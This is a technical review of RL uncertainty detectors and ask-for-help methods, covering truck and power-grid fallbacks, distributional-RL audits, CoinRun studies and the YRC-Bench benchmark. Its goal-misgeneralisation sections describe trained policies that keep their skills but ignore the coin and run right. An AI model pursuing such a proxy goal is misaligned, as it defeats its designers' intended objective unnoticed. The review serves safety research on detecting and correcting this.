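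The 2021 rule is simpler because it checks only the preferred action. A truck had to cross a junction where obstacles hid some of the traffic. Its fallback was to stop, but only if it could do so before the junction, since stopping in the middle could cause a collision. The crossing cars drove at up to 15 metres per second in training, and Hoel and colleagues raised the maximum to 25 in the tests. Without a limit on how much the action's estimated values could vary, collisions became much more common. A strict limit kept collisions close to zero, but more episodes ran out of time because the truck stood waiting.

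Fewer collisions alone don't show that the ensemble identified the dangerous moments, because a truck that never moves also avoids collisions at the junction. None of the three driving studies compared its rule with one that used the fallback equally often but at random. The highway examples and the rise in fallback use at higher speeds suggest that the networks responded to unfamiliar traffic, but they don't show how much better than chance the timing of the fallback was.

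The detector can also have faults that don't show up in familiar traffic. With less weight on the fixed random parts, or with fewer networks, the truck still drove reasonably well in the conditions it had trained for, but the value estimates varied too little in faster traffic for the rule to catch dangerous decisions. Too much weight on the fixed parts causes the opposite problem, because the trained parts then struggle to compensate for them. A developer would have to test the detector on situations outside the training data to check the settings.

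### Bootstrap ensembles and dropout

Dropout would produce varied value estimates with less computation than an ensemble, but early evidence favoured ensembles. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained value networks on a grid of 12 by 4 cells. The agent started in the left half and had to get past a wall to a goal in the right half. They created an unfamiliar world by swapping the sides of the start and the goal.

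They compared two kinds of dropout with two bootstrap ensembles, one with added priors. Each ensemble had ten output layers on top of shared hidden layers, and each dropout estimate used ten passes. At intervals over 10,000 training episodes, they measured the variance of the chosen action's value in both worlds and averaged it over 30 runs.

With both ensembles, the variance was higher in the swapped world throughout training, and it fell in the familiar world as the agent gained experience. Adding priors widened the gap between the two worlds. With dropout, the variance was sometimes higher in the swapped world, especially early in training, but later it was higher in the familiar world. The variance in the familiar world sometimes grew with training.

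Ordinary dropout's result may be due to its fixed rate, which keeps the outputs varying however much data the network has seen. The fixed rate can't be the full explanation, because the second kind, concrete dropout, learns its own rates and did no better. Sedlmeier and colleagues left open whether the problem was general or due to their small grid.

Their follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), added an environment with continuous states. It also added a threshold equal to the mean variance in training plus one standard deviation. If the variances followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag about 16% of familiar states. As before, the ensembles detected unfamiliar states reliably, but concrete dropout failed to. The ensembles did better the more the environment differed from training.

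These results support using bootstrap ensembles with value-based agents, but they may not apply to PPO, for which Bykovets and colleagues had trouble training ensembles at all.

### A power network with an optimiser in reserve

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) combines ensembles with dropout and derives the threshold from harmful decisions instead of familiar ones. Zhang trained a policy to run a simulated local power network, keeping costs low without overloading lines or letting voltages leave their permitted range. In the larger of two test cases, the policy controlled 102 generators, 13 storage systems, 10 capacitor banks and a transformer.

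Several value networks predict the whole distribution of total reward, known as the return distribution, for the policy's action. Running each network several times with dropout gives B predictions in all. If z_b(q) is the return at quantile q in prediction b, and z̄(q) is the average over all predictions, the epistemic score is

u(s,a) = (1/B) Σ_b ∫₀¹ (z_b(q) − z̄(q))² dq

Suppose one prediction gives returns of −20 or −10 with equal probability, and another gives −16 or −6. Their average quantiles are −18 and −8, each prediction differs from the average by 2 at both quantiles, and the score is 4. If both predictions gave −20 or −10, the score would be 0, even though the outcome would be just as random. The score is not divided by the mean, which matters here because costs make the returns negative.

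To set the threshold, Zhang uses separate calibration data and a reference policy that performs well. A calibration state is critical if the learned policy earns much less reward than the reference or violates the network's limits much more. The threshold is then a low quantile of the scores in these critical states:

τ = the ε-quantile of u(s, π(s)) over all critical states s

The learned policy acts if u < τ. Otherwise, an optimisation program finds the cheapest settings for the current time step that satisfy a simplified model of the network. With 200 critical states and ε = 0.10, the threshold would be about the 20th-lowest score, and the optimisation program would handle about 180 of those states.

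This method fixes the share of critical calibration states that the rule misses, but it doesn't control the rate of false alarms, as a percentile of familiar scores would. The miss rate holds only for new critical states like those in the calibration data. Zhang took the critical calibration states from artificial changes such as surges in demand, drops in solar power and price spikes.

| ε | Episodes that used the fallback | Extra constraint cost removed in critical states |
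|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 0.20 | 61.5% | 88.0% |

In this table, extra constraint cost is how much more the learned policy violated the limits than the reference did. At ε = 0.10, the fallback also recovered 90.7% of the lost reward.

Any rule that used the fallback this often would have produced part of this improvement. If the optimiser had taken over in a random 75.8% of episodes and removed all the extra cost in each, we would expect a reduction of about 76%. Random selection would therefore leave roughly 24% of the extra cost, while selection by the score left 6%. For ε = 0.20, the same calculation gives about 38% and 12%. The score is clearly useful for selecting episodes, but the learned policy kept control of only a minority of them. A separate fallback rate for ordinary days would show how much work the policy could take over in practice, but Zhang does not report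 one.

Zhang also compared the score with four simple measures of how far a situation lies from the training data. They detected unfamiliar episodes about equally well, with an AUC of 0.971 to 0.986 for the score, using ensembles of different sizes, and 0.967 to 0.977 for the simple measures. The score was much better at identifying the episodes in which unfamiliarity did harm. Its rank correlation with lost reward, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, was 0.61, compared with −0.22 to −0.16 for the simple measures. Its correlation with extra constraint cost was 0.46, compared with 0.04 to 0.11. This is probably the best evidence in this section for using value estimates, because a fallback is worthwhile only where the policy would do badly.

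The score also tended to rise when an attacker falsified sensor readings, even if the attacker had full access to the model. But these attacks aimed to lower the predicted return or raise the predicted cost, and Zhang did not test an attacker who also tried to keep the networks in agreement.

### Checking predicted risk against real outcomes

The spread of a return distribution can also serve as a warning, even when the networks agree. It represents aleatoric uncertainty, such as whether a hidden car will emerge at a junction. Hoel and colleagues gave their 2021 agent a second limit, on the standard deviation of the predicted returns, and tested it in familiar traffic.

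| Limit on predicted returns | Limit on disagreement | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

The limit on predicted returns reduced collisions but made the truck take longer to cross. A second limit, on disagreement between the networks, eliminated the remaining collisions and added only 1.7 seconds to the crossing, while tightening the first limit to 1.0 added 23.9 seconds.

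These results don't show that the predicted distributions were accurate, and an audit by Prasad (2026), *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, gives reasons to doubt that they were. The audit tested three algorithms that learn return distributions (QR-DQN, C51 and IQN) on small versions of three Atari games. Prasad saved the state of a game, restarted from it 2,000 times with each of the agent's two top-rated actions, and compared the actual returns with the predicted ones.

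Prasad looked for states where the agent predicted a trade-off in risk between the two actions. He measured this by

Δ = W − |μ₁ − μ₂|

where W is the average gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. If one action always returns 5 and the other returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, W is 5, the means are equal and Δ is 5. If the second action always returns 7 instead, W and the difference in means are both 2, so Δ is 0. The second action is then simply better, and there is no risk to weigh.

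Most of the largest predicted trade-offs didn't exist. Among the top 2% of states by Δ, Prasad could refute 84% of QR-DQN's predictions in Breakout, 84% in Seaquest and 66% in Asterix. In some of these Breakout states, the agent had lost the ball. All 2,000 restarts then gave the same return, but the network still predicted a difference in risk.

He also tested whether the predictions helped choose the safer action, defined as the one with the better average return in the worst 10% of outcomes. The baseline chose by the higher mean alone. The test covered only highly ranked states where the restarts showed a clear difference in risk.

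| QR-DQN | States | Safer action, using predicted risk | Safer action, using the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |

In Seaquest, the figure for predicted risk fell to 24% when Prasad used the worst quarter of outcomes instead, so following the prediction was worse than choosing at random. The samples are small, but the other algorithms were inconsistent too. IQN did better than the baseline in Breakout and worse in Asterix, while C51 did worse in all three games. Prasad found no way to tell from the model alone when its recommendations would help.

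The audit could detect real trade-offs. In a simple corridor where the agent chose between a fixed reward and a gamble of known size, the audit confirmed 97% of the predictions, and QR-DQN picked the safer action at least 99% of the time. Averaging five networks removed some false trade-offs in the Atari-style games, but most of the largest remained.

Prasad's results concern chance within familiar games. They don't test whether value networks disagree more in unfamiliar states, so they barely weaken the evidence for the limits on disagreement. They are relevant to the limit on predicted returns, although that limit uses the total spread for one action, while Prasad examined differences between two actions.

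False trade-offs may also matter for Zhang's score, which compares whole return distributions. Prasad found that networks trained from different random starts produced different false trade-offs. If Zhang's networks do the same, these errors would increase the measured disagreement between them, even in familiar states. Comparing only the mean returns would exclude differences in the distributions' shape, but Zhang did not test this.

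## CoinRun: asking for help when the action distribution is flat

The measure of action spread that takes the least compute is how evenly a PPO policy divides its probability among the actions. A flat distribution can mean that several actions are equally good, so using flatness as a signal to ask for help requires a reason to expect flatter distributions in unfamiliar states.

### Why training might make a policy decisive

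Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, give a reason to expect flatter action distributions in unfamiliar states. In most states the best behaviour is not random, so a policy that learns to earn more reward has to concentrate its probability on fewer actions in the states it trains on. In states outside its training, the probability may stay spread across many actions. Their detector, PEOC, therefore scores each state by the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, and a high score marks the state as unfamiliar.

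The researchers tested PEOC on CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies, obstacles and chasms to reach a coin at the right end, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels at random, and the policy's input is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers trained 40 PPO policies, each on its own set of four levels, and kept the eight that reached the maximum reward. They treated states from each policy's four training levels as familiar and states from newly generated levels as unfamiliar.

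They compared PEOC with three general anomaly detectors that train only on familiar images. One is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input and should reconstruct unfamiliar images badly. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, generate artificial outliers to train on.

| Detector | Median AUC over eight policies |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy after the first training update | 0.74 |
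| Policy entropy at the end of training | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |

Entropy fell during training, as the hypothesis predicts, but the fully trained policy was the worst detector. AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76 across the eight policies. The best detector was a policy that had learned almost nothing, so decisiveness in familiar states can hardly explain its success. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later concentrates on those that matter for reward, which may be less useful for recognising a new level.

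A developer could keep the early version as a separate detector of unusual images, but its entropy would not show whether the policy in control was undecided.

The test also counted every new level as unfamiliar, including levels that the policy could complete. Sedlmeier and colleagues left open how PEOC would behave with a policy that performs well on new levels.

### A policy that learned to go right

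A policy can also keep its skills in a new situation but act as if it had a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained PPO policies on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right end, then moved the coin to random places. The policies still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one over the other.

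The policy still collects many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in *CoinRun* on 100,000 ordinary levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. In one level, the trained policy kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

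Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable to test whether the policy was heading for the wall itself. The policy kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

The same researchers took a policy that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding the times it got stuck, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The policy clearly favoured colour over shape, even though its training had not distinguished between them.

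PEOC's hypothesis gives little reason to expect high entropy in such cases. For a policy that has learned to go right, the best action is usually just as clear whether or not a coin is in view.

### Five measures and an expert on call

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a policy with the wrong goal could recover by asking for help. They trained one PPO policy on levels with the coin at the right end and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The expert stood in for a human supervisor. The first policy then played 1,000 test levels with the coin moved. Whenever its selection rule triggered a request for help, the expert chose the action for that step.

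They tried five measures of confidence:

- **Highest probability:** the rule asks for help if the most probable action has a low probability.
- **Highest logit:** the rule asks if the highest logit is low. Logits are the network's raw scores for the actions before it converts them to probabilities.
- **Sampled probability:** the rule asks if the action that the policy has just drawn has a low probability.
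- **Sampled logit:** the rule asks if the drawn action has a low logit.
- **Entropy:** the rule asks if the entropy of the action probabilities is high.

These measures can disagree. If three actions have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the highest probability suggests confidence, but the sampled probability is only 0.05 in one draw out of ten. Logits also carry some information that probabilities lose. Logits of 4, 1 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, −1 and −1, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, but the highest logit is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

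Each measure's thresholds were percentiles of its values in the training levels. Trinh and colleagues compared the rules at equal request rates instead of penalizing use of the expert's time.

With each of the five measures, the policy earned more reward than it did without help, even when it rarely asked, and the measures did not differ significantly.

Trinh and colleagues found that the request rate in the test levels stayed very close to the chosen percentile, which is the rate in training. If the moved coin made the policy less confident, we would expect more requests in the test levels, so this was already a sign that the measures were not detecting the moved coin.

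### Requests came at the wall

In the individual runs the researchers examined, the policy asked for help most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, so it had usually made its mistake by the time it asked.

High entropy at the wall fits PEOC's hypothesis. In training, an episode ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so the agent had little experience of being at the wall without a coin there. The measures may well have detected an unfamiliar state, but not the one where asking for help mattered.

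The action distribution may also be flat because several actions have the same effect. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of CoinRun with nine actions, three of which do nothing. A policy that was certain to stand still could divide its probability equally among those three, giving a highest probability of only 0.33 and an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, exactly half the maximum for nine actions. At a solid wall, pressing right also has little effect, so even more actions become interchangeable. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before measuring confidence would remove this effect, but Trinh and colleagues do not report doing so.

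Help at the wall is also less useful because the expert controls only one step at a time. Suppose the coin is far to the left, the expert always steps left, and the policy always steps right. The agent then moves left on average only if the expert takes more than half of the steps, so occasional requests would leave it at the wall. In the middle of the level, a single expert action may be enough, for instance if it stops the agent from jumping over the coin.

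### Asking at random did better

Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect the unusual image directly. They used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores a new input by its distance from that point. They tested one version on the raw image and another on the output of the policy's second-to-last layer. The raw-image version barely outperformed the five confidence measures, perhaps because the coin takes up very few pixels. The version that used the layer's output did better.

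A random rule, which asked for help with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than all five confidence measures and about as well as the Deep SVDD versions. The Deep SVDD version based on the policy's features spread its requests throughout the level, much like the random rule, and the researchers found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

They suspect that asking at random did well because the requests came early. For example, suppose the agent crosses a level in 100 steps and then spends 900 steps at the wall before time runs out. If it asks for help at 10% of steps, it makes 100 requests. About 10 come before the wall if it asks at random, but all 100 may come at the wall if it asks only where its action distribution is flattest.

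This advantage depends on the game. In CoinRun, the expert can often redirect the agent at any of several steps before it passes the coin. If there are 10 such steps, an agent that asks for help at random on 10% of steps will ask during at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If only one step matters, as when an agent stands next to lava, the probability is 10%. In such a game, a confidence measure that triggered a request just before the fatal step could easily beat random requests.

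A fairer test would compare the confidence measures with a rule that asks for help at random but makes as many requests as they do in each part of the level, which would separate the timing of the requests from the choice of states. Trinh and colleagues did not run this comparison. But bad timing cannot fully explain the measures' poor performance, because they seldom responded to the coin when it was in view.

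In a notice about the study, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley (CHAI, 2024) reports that asking for help "mostly" reduces goal misgeneralisation, though the methods have substantial weaknesses. Random requests did better than the five measures, so the improvement probably came mostly from the expert, which had learned to get the coin. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later extended the comparison to a wider range of environments, where the advantage of asking early may be smaller.

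### Help policies trained on the test levels

Trinh and colleagues trained two help policies on the test levels to find out how much better a rule could do. At each step, a help policy chose only whether the original policy or the expert should act. A real system could not use this method because it would need experience of the new situation in advance.

A help policy that received the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% of the time when it was absent. Another, which received only the original policy's internal features, asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could choose whether to jump and how far, rather than in response to the coin. Many coins in the test levels lay on ledges, so asking there was a good strategy even without information about the coin's location.

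Both help policies did far better than all the other rules, and better than the expert acting alone. The original policy must therefore have chosen better actions than the expert in some states, possibly because it had practised a simpler task. This affects the comparison between rules, since asking the expert for help can replace a good action with a worse one.

### Does the policy represent the coin?

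Trinh and colleagues conclude that the policy's internal features contain no information about the coin. In training, a policy could collect every coin without recognising one, so PPO's objective did not favour preserving that information. If they are right, no confidence measure computed from those features could depend on the coin. Sedlmeier and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why PEOC got worse during training.

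Langosco and colleagues found similar evidence. They compared a trained PPO agent's value estimates on 950 images from different parts of the level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference anywhere.

The request rates are weaker evidence than they seem. A help policy may not use all the information in the features, especially if asking near ledges earns nearly as much reward without it. The rates of 6.1% and 13.4% also differ by more than a factor of two, so something in the features must vary with the coin's presence, even if it is only the shape of the terrain. Training a small classifier to predict from the features whether the image contains a coin would be a more direct test, but Trinh and colleagues do not report one.

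Other policies do represent the object they are meant to reach. Hilton and colleagues examined a PPO agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels for about 2 billion steps. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found a feature that responded to coins and affected the value estimate. The network once misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 channels, or groups of units, that track a piece of cheese in a different game and influence where the agent goes.

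These findings are compatible with the result for Trinh and colleagues' policy. Hilton and colleagues found the coin feature in a middle layer, while Deep SVDD used the penultimate layer, and information can be lost between the two. A feature that responds to coins beside a wall may also fail to respond to a coin in the open. But the findings make it unsafe to assume that every PPO policy trained on CoinRun lacks a coin detector. All five confidence measures came from the later layers of Trinh and colleagues' policy, so the more cautious conclusion is that the coin had little influence on those layers.

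### What dropout and ensembles could add

Trinh and colleagues did not try dropout or ensembles, but their explanation has clear consequences for both. Let s be an image with a coin, s′ the same image without it, and φ(s) the features in the penultimate layer. If the coin leaves no trace there, then

φ(s) = φ(s′)

and everything the network computes from these features is the same for both images. Dropout after this layer would still make individual passes vary, but it would produce the same range of actions with and without the coin. More passes would only measure that range more precisely. Dropout in earlier layers could give a different spread for the two images, provided those layers responded to the coin.

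An ordinary ensemble would probably consist of policies that all run past the coin, even though each member has its own features and some might represent the coin when others do not. Langosco and colleagues report that the wrong goal appeared consistently when they repeated training from different random starts. If five members each gave "right" a probability of 0.9 and agreed on the remaining probabilities, their mutual information would be 0, so even this measure, which is meant to detect missing experience, would give no warning.

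The members could still disagree about how to go right, for example about when to jump. If they disagreed most near ledges, an ensemble could ask for help at useful moments in this game without representing the coin. They might equally disagree most at the wall, in which case the ensemble would ask for help late, as the five confidence measures did. Only an experiment could show where they disagree most.

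Value ensembles have a similar problem. If each network's estimate depends on the distance to the end of the level and not on the coin, moving the coin will not make the estimates diverge. The fixed random parts that Hoel and colleagues added to their driving networks would respond to any change in the image, but moving the coin changes only a few pixels, so the response may be small.

Networks trained to predict what happens next should be more likely to represent objects that don't affect reward. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight anomaly detectors on a lunar landing game, and none of them uses policy entropy. One measures disagreement between networks that predict the next state, though the researchers treat this as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not a complete anomaly score. A similar detector for CoinRun would have to predict the coin along with the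 rest of the image. It might still miss a moved coin, because an error in so few pixels adds little to the total error.

### Settling which goal is right

All these detectors are meant to catch a problem that remains after training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show how easily ordinary training can produce a policy with this problem. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal can reduce reward, and let ε be how far the trained policy's average reward may fall below the best possible. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and α ≤ ε, training can end with a policy that always pursues the wrong goal.

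If a fraction α of the training levels separate the two goals, a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal has an average loss of at most α, because it loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others. For example, if α is 2% and training stops within 0.05 of the best average, it can stop with this policy. In Trinh and colleagues' training levels, α was 0 because the coin was always at the right end, so every member of an ensemble trained on those levels could learn the wrong goal.

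The theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible. In practice, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a policy with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and it could then find coins anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding such levels automatically. An adversary chooses levels where the policy's reward falls furthest short of the best possible, and the policy trains on those. If the policy ignores the coin, moving the coin increases this shortfall. In their grid tests, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they sometimes failed too. The approach requires training levels that separate the two goals and a correct reward in those levels. The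 researchers suggest that other approaches, such as Trinh and colleagues' requests for help, may be necessary when no such levels are available before deployment.

A system could also ask about the goal instead of the next action. Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE, a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. ACE looks for different explanations of the training reward, whereas ordinary ensembles combine several models. It collected images from 50 test levels without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person could then compare an example image for each and choose the correct one. After further training on test levels with the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. Without the person's answer, an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates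 got it 65.42% of the time, and the ordinary policy got it 59.13% of the time.

These figures do not show that ACE is better than asking for help step by step. ACE trained on images from the test levels, while Trinh and colleagues' confidence measures used only the training levels. The agent also still missed more than a quarter of the coins. But ACE's two candidates disagree when the coin is not at the right end, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble probably would not.

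## A benchmark of 19 environments: confidence rules against random requests

The CoinRun help study tested one game with one kind of change, so random requests may have done well there only because of how that game works. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, repeated the comparison in 19 environments. YRC stands for "yield-or-request control".

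In each environment, a novice first learns a set of tasks on its own. It then faces changed tasks alongside an expert that has mastered them. At every step, a coordinator decides which of the two acts. The coordinator can be a threshold on a confidence score or a trained network, but its designer must finalize it in advance, without access to the expert or the changed tasks.

### The environments

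The environments come from three collections. MiniGrid has small grid worlds that the agent sees only in part. In one, DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Procgen has video games with randomly generated levels, some of which take about 800 steps. The novice trains on easy levels, and the test uses hard ones. CLIPort has a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions, such as putting a block in a bowl. Its test includes object shapes and colours that the novice has never seen.

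For MiniGrid and Procgen, the expert is a PPO policy trained on the test tasks. For CLIPort it is a hand-written program. The novices did far worse than these experts on the changed tasks:

| Collection | Novice's return as a share of the expert's | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 12% to 43% | 23% |
| Procgen | 17% to 55% | 32% |
| CLIPort | 24% to 74% | 45% |

CoinRun is one of the Procgen games, but here the levels become harder and the goal stays the same. A novice may well become less confident on harder levels, whereas the policy in the help study confidently ran past a coin that had been moved. The benchmark therefore mostly tests loss of skill, and provides less evidence about policies that confidently pursue the wrong goal.

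### Charging for the expert's time

An expert who acted at every step would earn the most reward, so the benchmark charges for each step the expert takes. The reward at step t is

rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) − α · Gₑ/Tₑ if the expert acts

rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) if the novice acts

R is the ordinary reward, Gₑ is the expert's average total reward when it plays a whole episode, and Tₑ is the average length of such an episode. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for using the expert. At α = 0.5, leaving everything to the expert deducts about half of what the expert earns.

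If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, each expert step deducts 0.2α points, or 0.1 points at α = 0.5. A rule that earns 8 points and uses the expert for 20 steps scores 8 − 2 = 6 points after the deduction. Using the expert for all 50 steps scores 10 − 5 = 5, and a novice that earns 3 points alone scores 3.

Users will value an expert's time differently, so Danesh and colleagues measure the return at several values of α, plot it against α and take the area under the curve. In the example, the first rule's return falls from 8 to 4 as α goes from 0 to 1, which gives an area of 6. The areas are 5 for the expert alone and 3 for the novice alone. This area is an average return, not a ROC-AUC, so a value of 0.5 has no special meaning.

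If the penalties for using the expert are spread evenly from 0 to 1, using the expert all the time scores half of the expert's return on average. That beats using the novice alone wherever the novice earns less than half the expert's return, as it does on average in all three collections. A rule can therefore score respectably in many of these environments just by asking often, whether or not it picks good moments to ask.

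### Choosing a threshold by rehearsal

To choose a threshold, one would like to try several on the changed tasks with the expert present. Danesh and colleagues replace this trial with a rehearsal on the training tasks:

| Role | Real test | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The trained novice | A weakened novice |
| Expert | The expert | The trained novice |
| Tasks | Changed tasks | Training tasks |

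The trained novice can serve as the expert because it does well on the training tasks. The weakened novice is trained with the same algorithm but gets half the usual PPO training or, in CLIPort, 10 demonstrations instead of 100.

For a confidence score, the method works as follows:

1. Run the weakened novice on training tasks and record its score in every state.
2. Take the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile of these scores, which gives 11 candidate thresholds.
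3. Try each candidate in the rehearsal. The trained novice acts whenever the weakened novice's score is below the threshold.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest return after charges and use it in the real test.

The rehearsal assumes that a half-trained policy on familiar tasks resembles a fully trained policy on unfamiliar ones. Both perform badly, but perhaps for different reasons. A half-trained policy tends to spread its probability over many actions because training has not yet concentrated it, while a fully trained one can put most of its probability on a wrong action.

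This difference could make a threshold transfer badly. Suppose the threshold chosen in the rehearsal is 0.6, so the novice asks for help when its highest action probability is below 0.6. The weakened novice might fall below that in half of its states. If the real novice does so in only a tenth of the changed tasks' states, it will ask a fifth as often. Asking at random avoids this problem, since a rate of 50% of steps chosen in the rehearsal stays at 50% in the real test, although it may no longer be the best rate.

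The method also requires an estimate of how badly the novice does on the changed tasks, because the weakened novice's average return in the rehearsal should be close to the real novice's average return in the test. A rough estimate may be enough, since Danesh and colleagues got good results as long as the rehearsal return was no more than five times the test return. They call this assumption minimal because nobody could predict performance on the changed tasks while knowing nothing about them. Still, someone has to guess the novice's return or measure it by letting the novice fail on some of those tasks, which could be expensive or dangerous outside a simulator.

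### Twenty-three methods

Danesh and colleagues tested ten basic methods. Three are fixed rules, which always use the expert, always use the novice, or toss a fair coin at each step. The fourth asks at random with a rate chosen by rehearsal. Another five put a threshold on a confidence score: the highest logit, the highest probability, the margin between the two highest probabilities, the entropy, and a score called energy, which is

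ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the logit of action i. Like the highest logit, energy reflects the overall level of the logits, which the probabilities do not.

The tenth method is Deep SVDD, the anomaly detector from the CoinRun help study. Its input can be the raw observation, the novice's internal features, the novice's action probabilities, or any combination of these, which makes seven versions.

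For comparison, the researchers used PPO to train "oracle" coordinators on the changed tasks with the expert present, again with seven choices of input. Like the help policies in the CoinRun study, these serve only to estimate how well a coordinator could do. A person's judgment would not be a reliable standard, because people may not find the same situations difficult as an AI agent does and so can misjudge when it needs help, according to the documentation of Duo-AI, a framework for coordinating two agents.

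The study compared 4 + 5 + 7 + 7 = 23 methods, counting each choice of input separately. It trained more than 2,600 coordination policies and tested each method on 1,600 tasks per environment. This took 1,347 days of computation on one graphics processor, about 1,088 of them for the oracle coordinators.

### No winner, and a strong random rule

Excluding the oracle coordinators, no method had the highest average score in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that developers should try several methods on their own task, because a method that does well in one environment may not do well in another.

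That advice is sensible, but the count of wins doesn't show that different tasks suit different measures. If ten methods were equally good, each would win about two of the 19 environments by chance, and the luckiest would probably win three or more. The count also leaves out the size of each win, so a method that came a close second everywhere would have no wins.

Asking at random with a tuned rate was one of the strong methods, and it beat Deep SVDD in several environments. It is strong partly because rates of 0, 0.5 and 1 reproduce the three fixed rules, so a well-chosen rate should do at least as well as the best of them. A confidence score is worth using only if it identifies better moments to ask than random selection, and in many of these environments this advantage was evidently small or absent.

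The benchmark doesn't show exactly how small the benefit of using confidence to time requests is, because it tunes each method's request rate separately. A confidence rule might lose to random requests because it triggers requests at bad moments, or because its threshold transferred badly and it triggers too few. Comparing the two at equal request rates, as the CoinRun help study did, would separate these explanations.

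Methods tuned by rehearsal did better as a group than the fixed rules in 14 of the 19 environments, which Danesh and colleagues take as evidence that the rehearsal works. This evidence is weak if they mean that the best method in each of those environments was a tuned one. Seven of the ten methods are tuned, so a tuned method would come first in about 13 environments even if tuning made no difference.

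A more convincing test was to take the best tuned method in each environment and choose its settings using results on the changed tasks themselves. This barely raised the score in most environments, so the rehearsal had already found settings that were nearly as good. The exceptions were two Procgen games, CoinRun and BossFight.

### Confidence scores and the anomaly detector

The confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, according to an early version of the paper. In the CoinRun help study, by contrast, a version of Deep SVDD beat the same kind of confidence score. Harder levels may explain some of the difference, since they make the novice's choice of action more uncertain than a moved coin does.

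Deep SVDD's poor result might also come from a reversed threshold comparison. According to an appendix, the coordinator calls the expert when Deep SVDD's anomaly score is *below* the threshold. If a high score means an unusual state, as it normally does with this detector, the rule would ask for help in the most familiar states. The main text describes the opposite comparison, which would be right for Deep SVDD but wrong for the confidence scores. One of the descriptions is probably a slip, and the code may handle both kinds of score correctly. The code is worth checking before relying on the Deep SVDD result.

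In the same early version, simple methods came close to the oracle coordinators in three environments. The highest-logit rule matched them in DoorKey. In LavaGap, a grid world where stepping into lava ends the episode, the margin rule and a version of Deep SVDD came closest. In Climber, a Procgen game, the confidence rules were statistically indistinguishable from the oracles. Danesh and colleagues think the novice there was confident at familiar obstacles and unsure at unfamiliar gaps.

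In the other 16 environments, no simple method got that close to the oracles.

### Is a single threshold too simple?

Danesh and colleagues look for the source of this gap by splitting each method into two parts. A "proposer" supplies the candidate rules, such as the 11 thresholds, and a "validator" picks one of them, here by rehearsal. They then replace each part with an ideal version and measure how much the score improves.

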